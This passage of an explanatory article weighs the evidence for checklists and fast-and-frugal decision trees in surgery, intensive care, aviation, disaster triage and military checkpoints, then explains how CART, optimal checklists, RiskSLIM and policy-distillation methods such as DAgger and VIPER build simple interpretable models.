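| Haynes and colleagues | 3,733 / 3,955 | 1.5% → 0.8% | 11.0% → 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 109,341 / 106,370 | 0.71% → 0.65% | 3.86% → 3.82% |
| Haugen and colleagues | 2,212 / 2,263 | 1.6% → 1.0% | 19.9% → 11.5% |

Neither the Ontario changes nor the fall in deaths across the two Norwegian hospitals was statistically significant. The Ontario figures are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. A modest benefit is possible, and would still save many lives across a province, but the figures rule out anything like the near-halving in the first study.

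The Ontario hospitals had less room to improve, because their death rate before adopting the checklist was already lower than the eight hospitals' rate after adopting it. Administrative records also miss many complications that a researcher following each patient would find, which probably explains part of the difference between the complication rates of 3.86% and 11.0%. A review of 25 studies, summarised by the US patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, found fewer complications in poorly resourced hospitals but no clear benefit in developed countries, though Norway is an exception. The reviewers were also puzzled that in several studies deaths fell while complications did not, which is hard to explain if the checklist saves lives by preventing complications.

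Another explanation is that some hospitals adopted the list only on paper. According to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, argued in an editorial on the Ontario study that hospitals' own reports of 100% compliance were unlikely to be true. This is plausible given what airline crews did while an observer sat behind them. More recently, *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* (2026), an audit of a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, found that staff had not filled in the form for 38% of emergency operations and had paused before the incision in only 67%. Canadian supporters of the checklist attacked the Ontario study's method and conclusions in Longwoods, a health-policy publisher. At least two of them had co-authored the original eight-hospital study.

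Ontario is the better guide for a ministry deciding whether to make the list compulsory, because it reflects the compliance that real hospitals produce. The list may still work when teams use it properly, since poor compliance could explain the Ontario result.

### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

Bacteria can enter the blood along a central venous catheter, a tube placed in a large vein. In *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006) asked intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, to follow five practices: wash hands, use full sterile barriers, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid the groin where possible, and remove catheters that are no longer needed. The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months, and the median fell from 2.7 to zero within three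 months. *Hand washing, barrier protection, and other procedures can reduce catheter-related bloodstream infections*, a summary by the study's funder, AHRQ, reports a sustained reduction of 66%, estimated with a statistical model.

The checklist was one part of a larger programme. The units also appointed team leaders, put the supplies together on one cart, received regular reports of their infection rates, and let staff stop a colleague who skipped a step, except in an emergency. Wiki Journal Club's *Keystone ICU Project* adds that the wider project included a daily goals sheet to improve communication. Peter Pronovost conceded to American Medical News (2007) that greater attention to the problem, rather than the particular measures, might have produced the result.

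England then tried to repeat it in more than 200 intensive care units, in a programme called Matching Michigan. Infections fell by more than 60% and reached Michigan's low rates, Infection Control Today reported, though the English units had started with about half of Michigan's initial rate. The researchers concluded in *'Matching Michigan'* that the decline was probably part of a wider trend, at a time when English hospitals were working hard on infections of all kinds. Hospitals had joined the programme in groups at different times, and the groups did not improve faster once their training began. Infections that patients had acquired before reaching intensive care also fell in parallel.

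The Michigan study had no comparison group, so a similar trend might explain some of its improvement too. Many English units may already have been following the five practices, leaving the programme little to add, so the English result does not show that the practices are useless.

### Teamwork, attention and the list itself

People using the surgical checklist introduce themselves and discuss what might go wrong, so it may work partly by making it easier for a nurse to speak up. In *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009), Atul Gawande, the senior author of the eight-hospital study, told the Harvard Gazette that the results pointed to substantial gaps in teamwork as well as in safety practices. After hospitals introduced the checklist, only 57% of patients received all six basic safety measures that his team tracked, up from 34%. Patient Safety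 Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* notes the resulting debate over whether the checklist or the change in culture around it caused the improvement.

A trial of emergency checklists separates the two better. In 2013, Alex Arriaga and colleagues put 17 operating-room teams from three Boston-area hospitals through 106 simulated crises, such as a cardiac arrest or a massive haemorrhage. Each team had written checklists for a randomly chosen half of its scenarios and worked from memory in the others (AHRQ, 2013). Teams missed 23% of the life-saving steps when working from memory and 6% with the checklists. AHRQ PSNet's *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* reports that every team did better with them. Because the same people worked under both conditions, their general level of teamwork cannot explain the difference.

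The trial measured missed steps, though, and involved no real patients. Giving a team a list of steps will almost inevitably improve its score on those steps, so the benefit to patients depends on whether the steps are right and whether the team remembers to fetch the list. 2 Minute Medicine's *Surgical crisis checklists improve performance during operating room crisis simulations* reports that most of the measured steps were the responsibility of nurses and anaesthetists, so the trial provides less evidence about surgeons.

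Newer studies point in the same direction but do not settle whether patients benefit. *Emergency Airway Management* (2025), a systematic review of written and electronic aids for helping patients who cannot breathe, found significant improvements in performance, mostly from a small number of very different studies. *Checklist- and algorithm-based simulation training produce comparable improvements* (2026), a cluster-randomised study of trauma teams, found that training built around a checklist and training built around an algorithm improved members' shared understanding of their roles by similar amounts.

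### US Airways flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 flew into a flock of birds shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The plane reached a peak altitude of only about 3,060 feet. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, took the controls and asked the first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, to get out the checklist for the loss of both engines. About three and a half minutes after the bird strike, they landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

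The checklist used on flight 1549 was three pages long and had three parts. *A320, vicinity LaGuardia New York USA, 2009* explains that its designers had assumed the engines would fail above 20,000 feet. The crew finished most of the first part but never started the other two. A crew with more height could have worked through such a list. In 1983, both engines of a Republic Airlines jet stopped at 35,000 feet because the pilots had apparently missed the fuel-pump switches when interruptions broke up their normal climb checklist. They ran the emergency checklist, switched on all the pumps, and had both engines running again by 12,200 feet, after descending more than seven times the height that flight 1549 reached.

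The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB (2010), found that Skiles spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight engines that had never stopped burning fuel and were too badly damaged to recover. He was correctly following the best checklist available. Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, before reaching that step in the checklist. The NTSB concluded that this improved the outcome by securing the electrical supply. It also judged that the crew would have been more likely to finish a checklist written for low altitude.

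The same hazard exists in medicine. *Getting ON-TRAC, a team-centred design study of a reflexivity aid* (2025) cites studies in which emergency aids increased workload, kept a team focused on the wrong problem, or led someone to pick the wrong list.

The NTSB recommended that designers consider how long a checklist takes and the order of its critical items, and add "opt outs or gates" to keep crews from getting stuck in the wrong part. A gate is a yes/no test. The simplest one for flight 1549 would have checked whether the aircraft was below a certain altitude and, if so, sent the crew to the steps for a forced landing. The test would have to use something the crew could see. The NTSB thought it unreasonable to expect pilots to diagnose complex engine damage, but their display showed the altitude. With a few gates, the checklist becomes a small decision tree, and someone has to choose the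 tests and thresholds, either from experience or by fitting them to past cases, as with checklists learned from data.

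## Decision trees and point scores for single decisions

Choosing the tests for a decision tree is easiest when each case needs only one decision and that decision does not affect what comes next. For example, a doctor decides whether a patient with chest pain needs intensive monitoring, and the decision does not affect the next patient's symptoms. The task is then classification, or sorting cases into categories using what the decision-maker can observe. A classification rule can err by missing a dangerous case or by raising a false alarm about a harmless one.

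### Fast-and-frugal trees in coronary care

A fast-and-frugal tree is a decision tree in which at least one answer to every question leads straight to a decision. A fast-and-frugal tree with five questions has six endpoints, whereas a full tree with five questions on every path has 32. The operator can often stop after one or two questions and never needs a calculator.

The best-known example comes from a rural hospital in Michigan. Doctors there sent about 90% of patients with suspected acute heart disease to the coronary care unit, and only 25% of those admitted had actually had a heart attack, according to Wegwarth, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, in *Smart strategies for doctors and doctors-in-training*. They attribute this to defensive medicine, because patients can sue a doctor for doing too little but not for doing too much. Lee Green and David Mehr proposed this tree:

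```
ST segment of the heart trace changed?    yes -> coronary care unit
chest pain the main complaint?            no  -> regular bed
any other factor on a short list?         yes -> coronary care unit

no  -> regular bed
```

The ST segment is one part of an electrocardiogram. The short list includes an earlier heart attack and the use of nitroglycerin for chest pain. For a patient with a normal electrocardiogram who came in because of chest pain and had a heart attack some years ago, the answers are no, yes and yes, so he goes to the coronary care unit. If he had come in mainly because of breathlessness, the second answer would have sent him to a regular bed. His earlier heart attack would not have counted, because no later fact can outweigh an earlier exit in a fast-and-frugal tree.

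The hospital's doctors had previously received a card listing about 50 probabilities. These were calculated from seven findings by logistic regression, which adds up weighted findings and converts the sum into a probability. For the same patient, the card gives a probability of 27%, and the doctor still has to decide whether that is high enough. Wegwarth and colleagues report that the tree identified a larger share of heart attacks than either the card or the doctors' own judgement, with comparatively few false alarms.

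The hospital's trial, however, tested the card, not the tree. *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* (Green and Mehr, 1997) reports that doctors had the card in alternate weeks and that it made no difference to their decisions. Use of the unit had already fallen sharply at least six months earlier, after a talk that explained the card. The doctors had apparently learned which facts mattered and could do without the arithmetic, which gave the researchers the idea for a simple tree. Only 89 patients entered the study during the trial year, so classifying a few heart attacks differently could change whether the tree or the card ranked higher.

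A related chest-pain rule had a larger test when a hospital made it standard practice. *Decision rule improves cardiac triage* reports that doctors sent 36% of patients who had no major complications to an observation unit or unmonitored ward, up from 21%. Of the 35 patients who did have major complications, 33 went to a monitored bed, compared with 8 of 9 before the change. The rule saved monitored beds, but nine earlier cases are too few to show how it affected patient safety.

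### START triage after disasters

After an earthquake or a bombing, responders have to sort many casualties quickly. Many use Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment (START), which dates from the 1980s and takes less than a minute per person. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison between simple triage and rapid treatment and Taiwan Triage and Acuity Scale*, applied it to the records of 105 people who came to a hospital after a 2018 earthquake in Taiwan. They used blood pressure where a responder at the scene would check the pulse:

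```
able to walk?                          yes -> minor (green)
breathing without help?                no  -> deceased (black)
30 or more breaths a minute?           yes -> immediate (red)
systolic blood pressure 80 or less?    yes -> immediate (red)
able to follow commands?               no  -> immediate (red)

yes -> delayed (yellow)
```

Every question has an exit, so START is a fast-and-frugal tree with four categories. The first question classified 79 of the 105 people. But the tree has no test for age or a blow to the head. An 87-year-old man with concussion could not walk but passed the remaining tests, so START placed him in the delayed category. The hospital's longer, computerised system had given him the highest priority, and he spent three days under observation in intensive care.

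*METASTART* (2021), a pooled analysis of 32 studies, found that START put 73% of casualties in the right category, 14% in one that was too urgent and 10% in one that was not urgent enough. It concluded that START is not accurate enough to rely on, though other disaster triage methods may be no better. Accuracy in individual studies ranged from 27% to 99%, partly because the studies mix responders' mistakes in applying the rule with cases where the rule gives the wrong category even when applied correctly.

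Exercises with invented casualties mostly measure the first kind. *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel Using START* (Wisnesky, Kirkland and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which non-professional responders with last-minute training in START sorted 94% of paper cases correctly, compared with 60% for those without it. *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time* reports 84% accuracy for 1,090 casualties in full-scale exercises.

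The second kind of failure occurs with real patients. *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents* describes an American study of 100 injured patients in which START rated 33% as less urgent than they were. A short tree can evidently contain the wrong tests even if it is easy to learn and follow.

### A tree for soldiers at vehicle checkpoints

A soldier at a checkpoint may have seconds to decide whether an approaching car carries a suicide bomber. NATO's guidelines in Afghanistan listed five levels of force, from shouting a warning to destroying the vehicle, but included almost nothing about when to move from one level to the next. Keller and Katsikopoulos, in *On the role of psychological heuristics in operational research*, studied 1,060 reports of such incidents from 2004 to 2009, which WikiLeaks had published. Seven of the incidents were successful suicide attacks.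 In the other 1,053, the people in the vehicle were not hostile, and 204 civilians were injured or killed. The soldiers had relied almost entirely on whether the driver slowed down, stopped or moved aside when signalled, and nearly always escalated if the driver did not.

Keller and Katsikopoulos wrote their tree before they obtained the reports. They drew on military literature and on interviews with German personnel, eight of them according to Science News' *Decision tree for soldiers could reduce civilian deaths*:

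```
more than one person in the vehicle?    yes -> not hostile
driver complying with signals?          no  -> hostile
any further sign of a threat?           yes -> hostile

no  -> not hostile
```

The first question reflects the experts' view that insurgents would not waste two attackers on one car. A further sign might be that the car matches an intelligence report. Applying the tree to the 1,053 harmless vehicles gives these figures:

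| Vehicle | Number | Civilians actually hurt | Civilians classified as hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than one occupant | 890 | 183 | 0 |
| One occupant, not complying | 74 | 10 | 74 |
| One occupant, complying, no further sign | 85 | 8 | 0 |
| One occupant, complying, further sign | 4 | 3 | 4 |

From the totals, Keller and Katsikopoulos conclude that the tree would have reduced civilian casualties from 204 to 78, or by more than 60%. The 204 are people who were hurt, whereas the 78 are people the tree would have classified as hostile, so the estimate assumes that soldiers would have hurt all 78. In the actual incidents, soldiers hurt 13 people in those 78 vehicles. But the estimate of zero casualties for cars with several occupants is too optimistic, because Keller and Katsikopoulos would still allow warning shots at vehicles classified as not hostile, and 33 of the 204 casualties came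 from incidents that went no further than a warning shot.

A retrospective estimate also doesn't show what soldiers would do with the tree. The person writing a report knows how many people were in the car, but a soldier watching it approach at dusk may not, and Keller and Katsikopoulos suggest that telescopic or infrared sights might be necessary. They also expect the tree to protect soldiers better, because it would flag any lone attacker who ignored signals or showed another warning sign. The reports contain too little information to confirm this, since almost all they record about the seven attackers is that each was alone. Insurgents who learned of the first question could also put a second person in the car. Keller and Katsikopoulos point out that the tree could then be adapted to the new data, but those data would include successful attacks. The tree would probably have spared many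 civilians, but nobody knows how many, or how many attackers it would have let through.

### How CART learns a tree from records

Experts had to write the checkpoint tree because the records contained too few attacks for a program to learn one. A program trained only on the harmless incidents would learn that no vehicle is hostile, and if the seven attacks were added, it would learn that every lone driver is hostile. With enough examples of both outcomes, a program can choose the tree's questions itself. The classic method is CART (classification and regression trees), which Leo Breiman and colleagues introduced in 1984.

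CART tries every available yes/no question and keeps the one that splits the cases into the two most uniform groups. The usual measure is Gini impurity, which for two outcomes is

2p(1 − p)

where p is the share of the group with the outcome. It is 0 if all cases in the group are alike and 0.5 if they are evenly mixed. Suppose that 4 of 10 invented patients had a heart attack, so the impurity at the start is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. The program compares two questions:

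| Question | Heart attacks if yes | Heart attacks if no | Average impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST segment changed? | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 0.32 |
| Chest pain the main complaint? | 3 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0.45 |

For the first question, the impurities are 0.375 in the "yes" group and 0.278 in the "no" group. Weighted by group size, they average 0.4 × 0.375 + 0.6 × 0.278 = 0.32. This is the lower of the two averages, so the question about the ST segment goes at the top of the tree. For a measurement such as blood pressure, CART tries a threshold between every pair of neighbouring values. It then repeats the search within each group until the groups are too small or the tree reaches a size limit. A tree that grows too far will overfit, meaning that it fits chance patterns in the records it was built from and does worse on new cases, so CART usually prunes it afterwards.

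CART is greedy, meaning it picks the best next question without looking further ahead. For example, two medicines might each be harmful alone but harmless together, with half of all patients taking each one, independently of the other. A first question about either medicine splits the patients into two groups, and half of each group is harmed. Neither question therefore reduces the impurity on its own, even though the two together predict the harm perfectly.

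### Optimal checklists and the optimality gap

A program can avoid this weakness by searching over whole models at once. *Learning Optimal Predictive Checklists* (Zhang, Morris and colleagues, 2021) does this for checklists that predict a condition when at least M of N items are true, unlike cockpit checklists, which remind people of forgotten steps. One checklist in the paper predicts that a patient will return to hospital within 30 days if at least three of six items apply, including a stay of at least 8 days, uncontrolled pain and recent substance abuse.

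For each candidate item j, a variable λⱼ is 1 if the list includes the item and 0 if not. With xᵢⱼ equal to 1 when item j is true of patient i, the list predicts the condition for that patient when

λ₁xᵢ₁ + λ₂xᵢ₂ + … + λ_d xᵢ_d ≥ M

Another variable for each patient must equal 1 whenever the prediction is wrong. The program minimises the sum of these variables, plus penalties on N and M so small that they only break ties, first in favour of a shorter list and then a lower threshold. Because the variables are whole numbers, this is an integer program. A solver divides the possible lists into groups and discards any group that cannot contain a better list than the best found so far. Users can add requirements, such as at most eight items or at most 5% missed cases.

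The solver may run out of time before it has ruled out every alternative. It then returns its best list together with a lower bound, an error rate that no permitted list can beat. The optimality gap is

1 − (lower bound / error of the best list found)

For a heart disease dataset, the best list found had an error of 13.6% on the training data and a gap of 54.5%, so no list of this kind can have a training error below 13.6 × (1 − 0.545) = 6.2%. A hospital that needs an error of 5% should therefore try a different type of model. If it needs 10%, it cannot tell whether no such list exists or the solver has failed to find one. When the program could choose among several thresholds for each measurement, the gap after an hour exceeded 50% on six of seven medical tasks. Even a gap of zero guarantees only that the list is the best possible for the training data, not for new patients.

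### Fitting a point score

A point score allows some items to count more than others. The 2HELPS2B score, which Aaron Struck and colleagues published in 2017, estimates a hospital patient's risk of seizures, mainly from a recording of brain activity. Five findings count one point each and a sixth counts two. The risk is

1 / (1 + e^(3 − score))

or 12% for one point, 50% for three and 88% for five. A doctor only has to add up the points and look up the risk.

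The traditional way to make such a score is to fit a logistic regression and round its weights. Rounding can do real damage. If four findings have weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.6, they become 0, 0, 0 and 2, so the score ignores three findings that together mattered three quarters as much as the fourth. RiskSLIM, the method by Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin behind the seizure score, searches directly for whole-number points that minimise

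average of log(1 + e^(−ys)) + C × (number of items used)

Here s is the patient's total, including a constant, and y is +1 if the patient had the condition and −1 if not. The first term is largest for confident but wrong predictions, and C sets how much accuracy an item must add to be included. Because the first term is curved, RiskSLIM approximates it from below with flat surfaces and solves the resulting integer program. It then adds another surface at the solution and repeats until the approximation is close enough. This procedure also gives an optimality gap. The checklists of Zhang and colleagues are a simpler case in which every item gets 0 points or 1.

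### Accuracy compared with opaque models

*FFTrees* (Phillips, Neth and colleagues, 2017) compared fast-and-frugal trees of at most four questions with other methods on ten datasets. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a method's accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative cases. The fast-and-frugal trees averaged 0.83, the same as random forests, which combine the votes of many large trees. Support vector machines, another opaque method, crashed on two datasets and averaged 0.86 on the other eight, where the fast-and-frugal trees averaged 0.85. The opaque methods ran with default settings, so tuning might have widened the difference. The fast-and-frugal trees used fewer than two facts per case on average.

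Zhang and colleagues compared their checklists of at most eight items with logistic regression and with XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many trees. They balanced the data so that guessing would give an error of 50%. The figures are percentages of wrong predictions on cases the models had not seen:

| Task | Checklist | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD diagnosis | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
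| Heart disease | 16.7 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| Death after cardiogenic shock | 22.6 | 21.6 | 26.3 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | 33.9 | 33.0 | 36.6 |
| PTSD diagnosis | 8.7 | 8.0 | 4.6 |
| Death in hospital | 29.2 | 25.0 | 28.0 |
| Death after treatment for kidney failure | 33.8 | 30.9 | 25.3 |

On the first four tasks, the checklist is either the most accurate or about one percentage point behind. On the last three it is 4 to 9 points behind, which for kidney failure means eight or nine extra mistakes per 100 patients. XGBoost did poorly on cardiogenic shock because it overfit, since its error on the training data was only 6.4%.

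Simple rules do relatively better when data are scarce. Keller and Katsikopoulos describe a comparison on 30 datasets. The best complex method beat the best fast-and-frugal tree by 82% to 78% when both learned from most of the data, but only by 76% to 75% when both learned from 15% of it.

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, restate Rudin's view that a readable model need not be less accurate, and add that neural networks generally have no advantage on tabular data, where each column is a meaningful feature. The claim about neural networks is now out of date, because Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, outperformed carefully tuned tree ensembles on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. Their result doesn't show how much less accurate a good point score would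 be on any of these datasets, but it means that comparisons with older opaque models may understate the accuracy lost by choosing a readable model. Rudin and colleagues agree that neural networks have the advantage on images and sound, where a single pixel or sample means little, and they recommend making the networks themselves more interpretable.

### The Rashomon set

Very different models often turn out about equally accurate. On the heart disease data, a checklist made by simplifying a regression had an error of 16.1%, the optimised checklist 16.7%, and both logistic regression and XGBoost 17.6%. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set consists of every model f, within some large class of models, for which

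error(f) ≤ error(best model) + ε

where ε is a small loss of accuracy that the user would accept.

Rudin and colleagues cite work by Lesia Semenova and others showing that a large Rashomon set is more likely than a small one to include an interpretable model. A large set will probably include one if simple models are spread across the space of possible models rather than clustered in one part of it.

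Noise helps to make the set large. Suppose chance events reverse the outcome in a share ρ of cases, whatever the features. A model that would otherwise be wrong with probability e then has an error of

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

With ρ = 0.3, error rates that would have been 5% and 10% become 32% and 34%. The difference shrinks from five percentage points to two, so more models fall within any given ε of the best. Hospital readmission may be a noisy domain like this, since every method in the table is wrong about a third of the time. The PTSD task has hardly any noise, because the "diagnosis" is a fixed calculation from the answers to a 20-question form. On that task, XGBoost makes about half as many errors as the checklist. The ADHD result suggests that a simple model can still do well when noise is low, if the true pattern is simple.

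The argument implies that a simple, accurate model is likely but not guaranteed, and the best kind of simple model depends on the problem. Phillips and colleagues give the example of ten features that each predict the outcome weakly and equally. A fast-and-frugal tree would do badly because it stops after a few of them, while a score with one point for each could do well. Equally accurate models can also disagree about a particular patient, and the data cannot establish which is right. Doctors can therefore choose the model with the most sensible items, but a patient's treatment may depend on a fairly arbitrary choice.

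### Decisions that change the next state

All these comparisons use a fixed set of cases. Misjudging one patient, for example, doesn't change the next patient's electrocardiogram. But when a policy balances a pole or adjusts a drug dose every few hours, each action affects the states it faces later. After a wrong push the pole leans further, and a few such pushes can lead to states that were rare or absent in the training data, where a simple tree may be much less accurate.

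Accuracy per decision is therefore a poor guide to return. If mistakes are independent, a tree that picks the right action 99% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting through 500 steps without a mistake. In cart-pole, most mistakes do no harm because the next push can correct them, but in other tasks a single mistake may end the episode. The argument from noise is also weaker here, since many of the simulated tasks used to test deep reinforcement learning have little or no noise.

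Even the checkpoint decision is not entirely a single decision, because the soldier's action can change the answer to the tree's second question. A warning shot may frighten a harmless driver into accelerating.

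## Copying a neural network's policy into a decision tree

CART learns from examples of correct decisions. No dataset of these exists for a task such as balancing a pole, but a trained neural network can generate as many examples as CART needs. In distillation, CART fits a tree (the student) to states paired with the actions that the network (the teacher) outputs for them. The student's performance depends heavily on which states the dataset includes.

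### Behaviour cloning and the states a good teacher avoids

The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which runs the teacher for some episodes, records each state and the teacher's action, and fits a tree to the records. The tree may agree with the teacher in nearly all the recorded states and still fail badly, because a good teacher rarely comes close to failure and the records therefore contain few examples of how to recover.

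*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) reports that copied policies in two video games failed in situations missing from their training examples. The copies were simple linear controllers, not trees. In a kart race, a human driver's laps were so alike that recording more of them did not stop the copy from falling off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the expert program always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the copy had no example of what to do when it was pressed against one, which happened often.

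Behaviour cloning also fails on lunar lander, a simulated task in which a spacecraft has to touch down gently and an average return of 200 counts as success. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) reports that rule lists copied this way crashed, with returns between −467 and −240. More detailed lists also crashed, even though they matched the teacher's actions more often in states the teacher visited.

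Ross and colleagues give a bound on the damage. Suppose an episode has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the copy disagrees with the teacher in a share ε of the states the teacher visits. If J is the expected total cost of an episode, then

J(copy) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

In an episode of T steps, the tree can make a mistake at any step, and each mistake can affect up to T steps. If the tree disagrees with the network on a fraction ε of steps, this gives an upper bound of εT² on the extra loss. With T = 500 and ε = 1%, the bound is 2,500. An episode's total loss cannot exceed 500, so the bound provides no useful guarantee even at 99% agreement.

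### DAgger and the student's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). It begins with behaviour cloning. The student then acts on its own, and the program records the states it gets into, including the bad ones. The teacher names the action it would have taken in each. The program adds these state-action pairs to the earlier ones, fits a new student, and repeats the cycle, keeping the student that does best in validation. After 15 rounds of about one lap each, the controller in the kart race no longer fell off the track.

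A neural network suits this procedure because it can name an action for any state at almost no cost, whereas a human expert would have to judge thousands of situations that someone else had created. DAgger's bound is

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε + a lower-order term

Here ε is the lowest rate of disagreement with the teacher that the chosen type of model can achieve on the states the successive students visit. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 2, then 500 steps with 1% disagreement add about 10 to the total cost instead of 2,500.

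Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*, tested a method closely related to DAgger on seven control tasks. They point out that a teacher's records are lopsided as well as incomplete, since a program that balances a pole well keeps it nearly upright almost all the time. Trees fitted to the teacher's episodes did not solve lunar lander even at depth 10, but a tree of depth 2 solved it when states the student visited were added to the data.

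That tree is less simple than its depth suggests, because it is an oblique tree, in which each test multiplies all eight measurements by weights and compares the sum with a threshold. When Engelhardt and colleagues restricted the trees to one measurement per test, adding the student's states did not solve lunar lander by depth 10 either. They also tried training trees on the teacher's actions in randomly chosen states. This worked on lunar lander but badly on Acrobot, a two-link arm that has to swing upwards, where a tree with a single test had been enough when trained on the teacher's own episodes. In another task, the random states included some that no sensible policy would reach, and the teacher's actions there were arbitrary.

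Training a student on the states it visits itself generally seems to work better than training it on the states its teacher visits. Kohler and colleagues reached the same conclusion after distilling about 40,000 policies, though on simple control tasks the students nearly always matched their teachers.

### How VIPER weights each state

DAgger treats all disagreements alike, although a wrong action may be harmless in one state and disastrous in another. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which uses the teacher's Q-function to distinguish them. Each state s has the weight

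w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the return the teacher can expect from s. The minimum is the return after the worst available action, with the teacher in control from then on. The weight is therefore the most that a single mistake in s can cost. The whole procedure is:

```
make the teacher the current policy
repeat N times:
    run the current policy and record the states
    record the teacher's action in each state
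    add these pairs to all earlier pairs
    draw a sample, favouring states with high weights
    fit a tree to the sample with CART
    make this tree the current policy
keep the best of the N trees
```

An invented example shows how the weights can change the tree. A delivery robot can drive fast or slowly, and the program has collected 100 states:

| Situation | States | Q(fast) | Q(slow) | Teacher's action | Weight |
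|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth floor, no stairs | 64 | 50 | 45 | fast | 5 |
| Rough floor, no stairs | 30 | 44 | 45 | slow | 1 |
| Smooth floor, stairs ahead | 6 | 0 | 40 | slow | 40 |

Suppose the tree is limited to one question. Without weights, CART chooses the candidate question with the lower average Gini impurity. "Is the floor rough?" gives 0.11 and "Are there stairs ahead?" gives 0.41, so CART chooses the question about the floor. The resulting tree agrees with the teacher in 94 of the 100 states, but in the other six it drives the robot down the stairs at full speed.

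With weights, the three situations count for 64 × 5 = 320, 30 × 1 = 30 and 6 × 40 = 240. The stairs make up 41% of the sample instead of 6%. The impurity is 0.46 for the question about the floor and 0.09 for the question about stairs, so CART chooses the question about stairs. This tree agrees with the teacher in only 70 states, but its 30 mistakes have a total weight of 30, compared with 240 for the other tree's six mistakes.

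The weight in this example exactly matches the loss from choosing the wrong action because there are only two actions. If the robot could also crawl, with a Q-value of 39 near the stairs, that value would be only 1 lower than for driving slowly, but VIPER would penalise crawling as heavily as driving fast. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) criticise VIPER for this in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* and instead penalise each action by its own estimated loss.

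Some teachers, such as networks trained by policy gradient methods, have no Q-function. For these, Bastani and colleagues substitute the logarithm of the probability that the teacher gives each action. The weight then measures how much the teacher's probabilities differ between actions, which may not reflect how much the choice of action affects the return.

### Critical states and the performance bound

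Bastani and colleagues call a state critical if a wrong action in it forfeits all later rewards. In a task with critical states, DAgger's factor u can be as large as T, and its bound is then no better than the T²ε of behaviour cloning. The bound for the weighted method has no such factor:

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + Tε + a lower-order term

The ε in this formula is the weighted training loss, so it measures lost return instead of the number of disagreements. In the robot example, DAgger's bound treats every mistake as if it lost 40, the most any mistake can lose. This gives 0.30 × 40 = 12 per step for the tree that splits on stairs and 0.06 × 40 = 2.4 for the tree that splits on the floor. The weighted loss is lower for the safer stairs tree, at 0.3, than for the floor tree, at 2.4. Mistakes in critical states still count in full, so the new bound is an improvement only if the student gets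 those states right.

Bastani and colleagues construct an extreme case in which a policy that agrees with the teacher at every step but one earns no reward, while a policy that agrees at only one step earns almost the maximum.

The proof applies to a version called Q-DAgger, not to VIPER itself. Q-DAgger requires a loss that is convex in the policy's parameters (roughly, a loss surface with a single valley) and a learning method whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy. Decision trees satisfy neither condition, and Bastani and colleagues describe their use of CART as a heuristic. A user therefore has to measure a VIPER tree's return by running it.

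### VIPER's tree sizes and scores in 2018

Bastani and colleagues' main test was the Atari game Pong, with the positions and movements of the ball and paddle as inputs instead of pixels. The best possible score is 21, which their deep Q-network achieved. These are the smallest trees that reached each score:

| Score in Pong | VIPER, nodes | DAgger, nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
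| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

On a 200-step version of cart-pole, a tree with a single test earned the full return. A 31-node tree played a simplified form of Pong perfectly in 50 test games, but a later attempt to prove that it never loses found a starting position from which it can lose. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree's return was 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the neural network it copied, but the tree had 9,757 nodes.

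Later work gives clearer support for training on the student's states than for weighting the training data. Li and colleagues ran VIPER on Pong with states from the teacher only, and its score fell from 21.0 to −7.6. They also compared this reduced VIPER with plain behaviour cloning on three simple control tasks at six tree sizes. Behaviour cloning did better in 13 of the 18 comparisons and tied in two, so weighting alone seems to have hurt performance more often than it helped. However, Li and colleagues matched full VIPER on Pong using only the teacher's states and their own measure of loss, so a finer measure of the loss from each action can sometimes make up for the missing student states.

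In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) found no advantage for the weights either. On the original Atari version of Pong, weighted and unweighted trees of the same size did about equally well on average. Their trees could also test the difference between two measurements, such as the ball's height minus the paddle's, and the team limited the number of leaves instead of the depth. Either change might explain why they could not reproduce VIPER's tenfold saving.

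### Trees with up to 1,024 leaves

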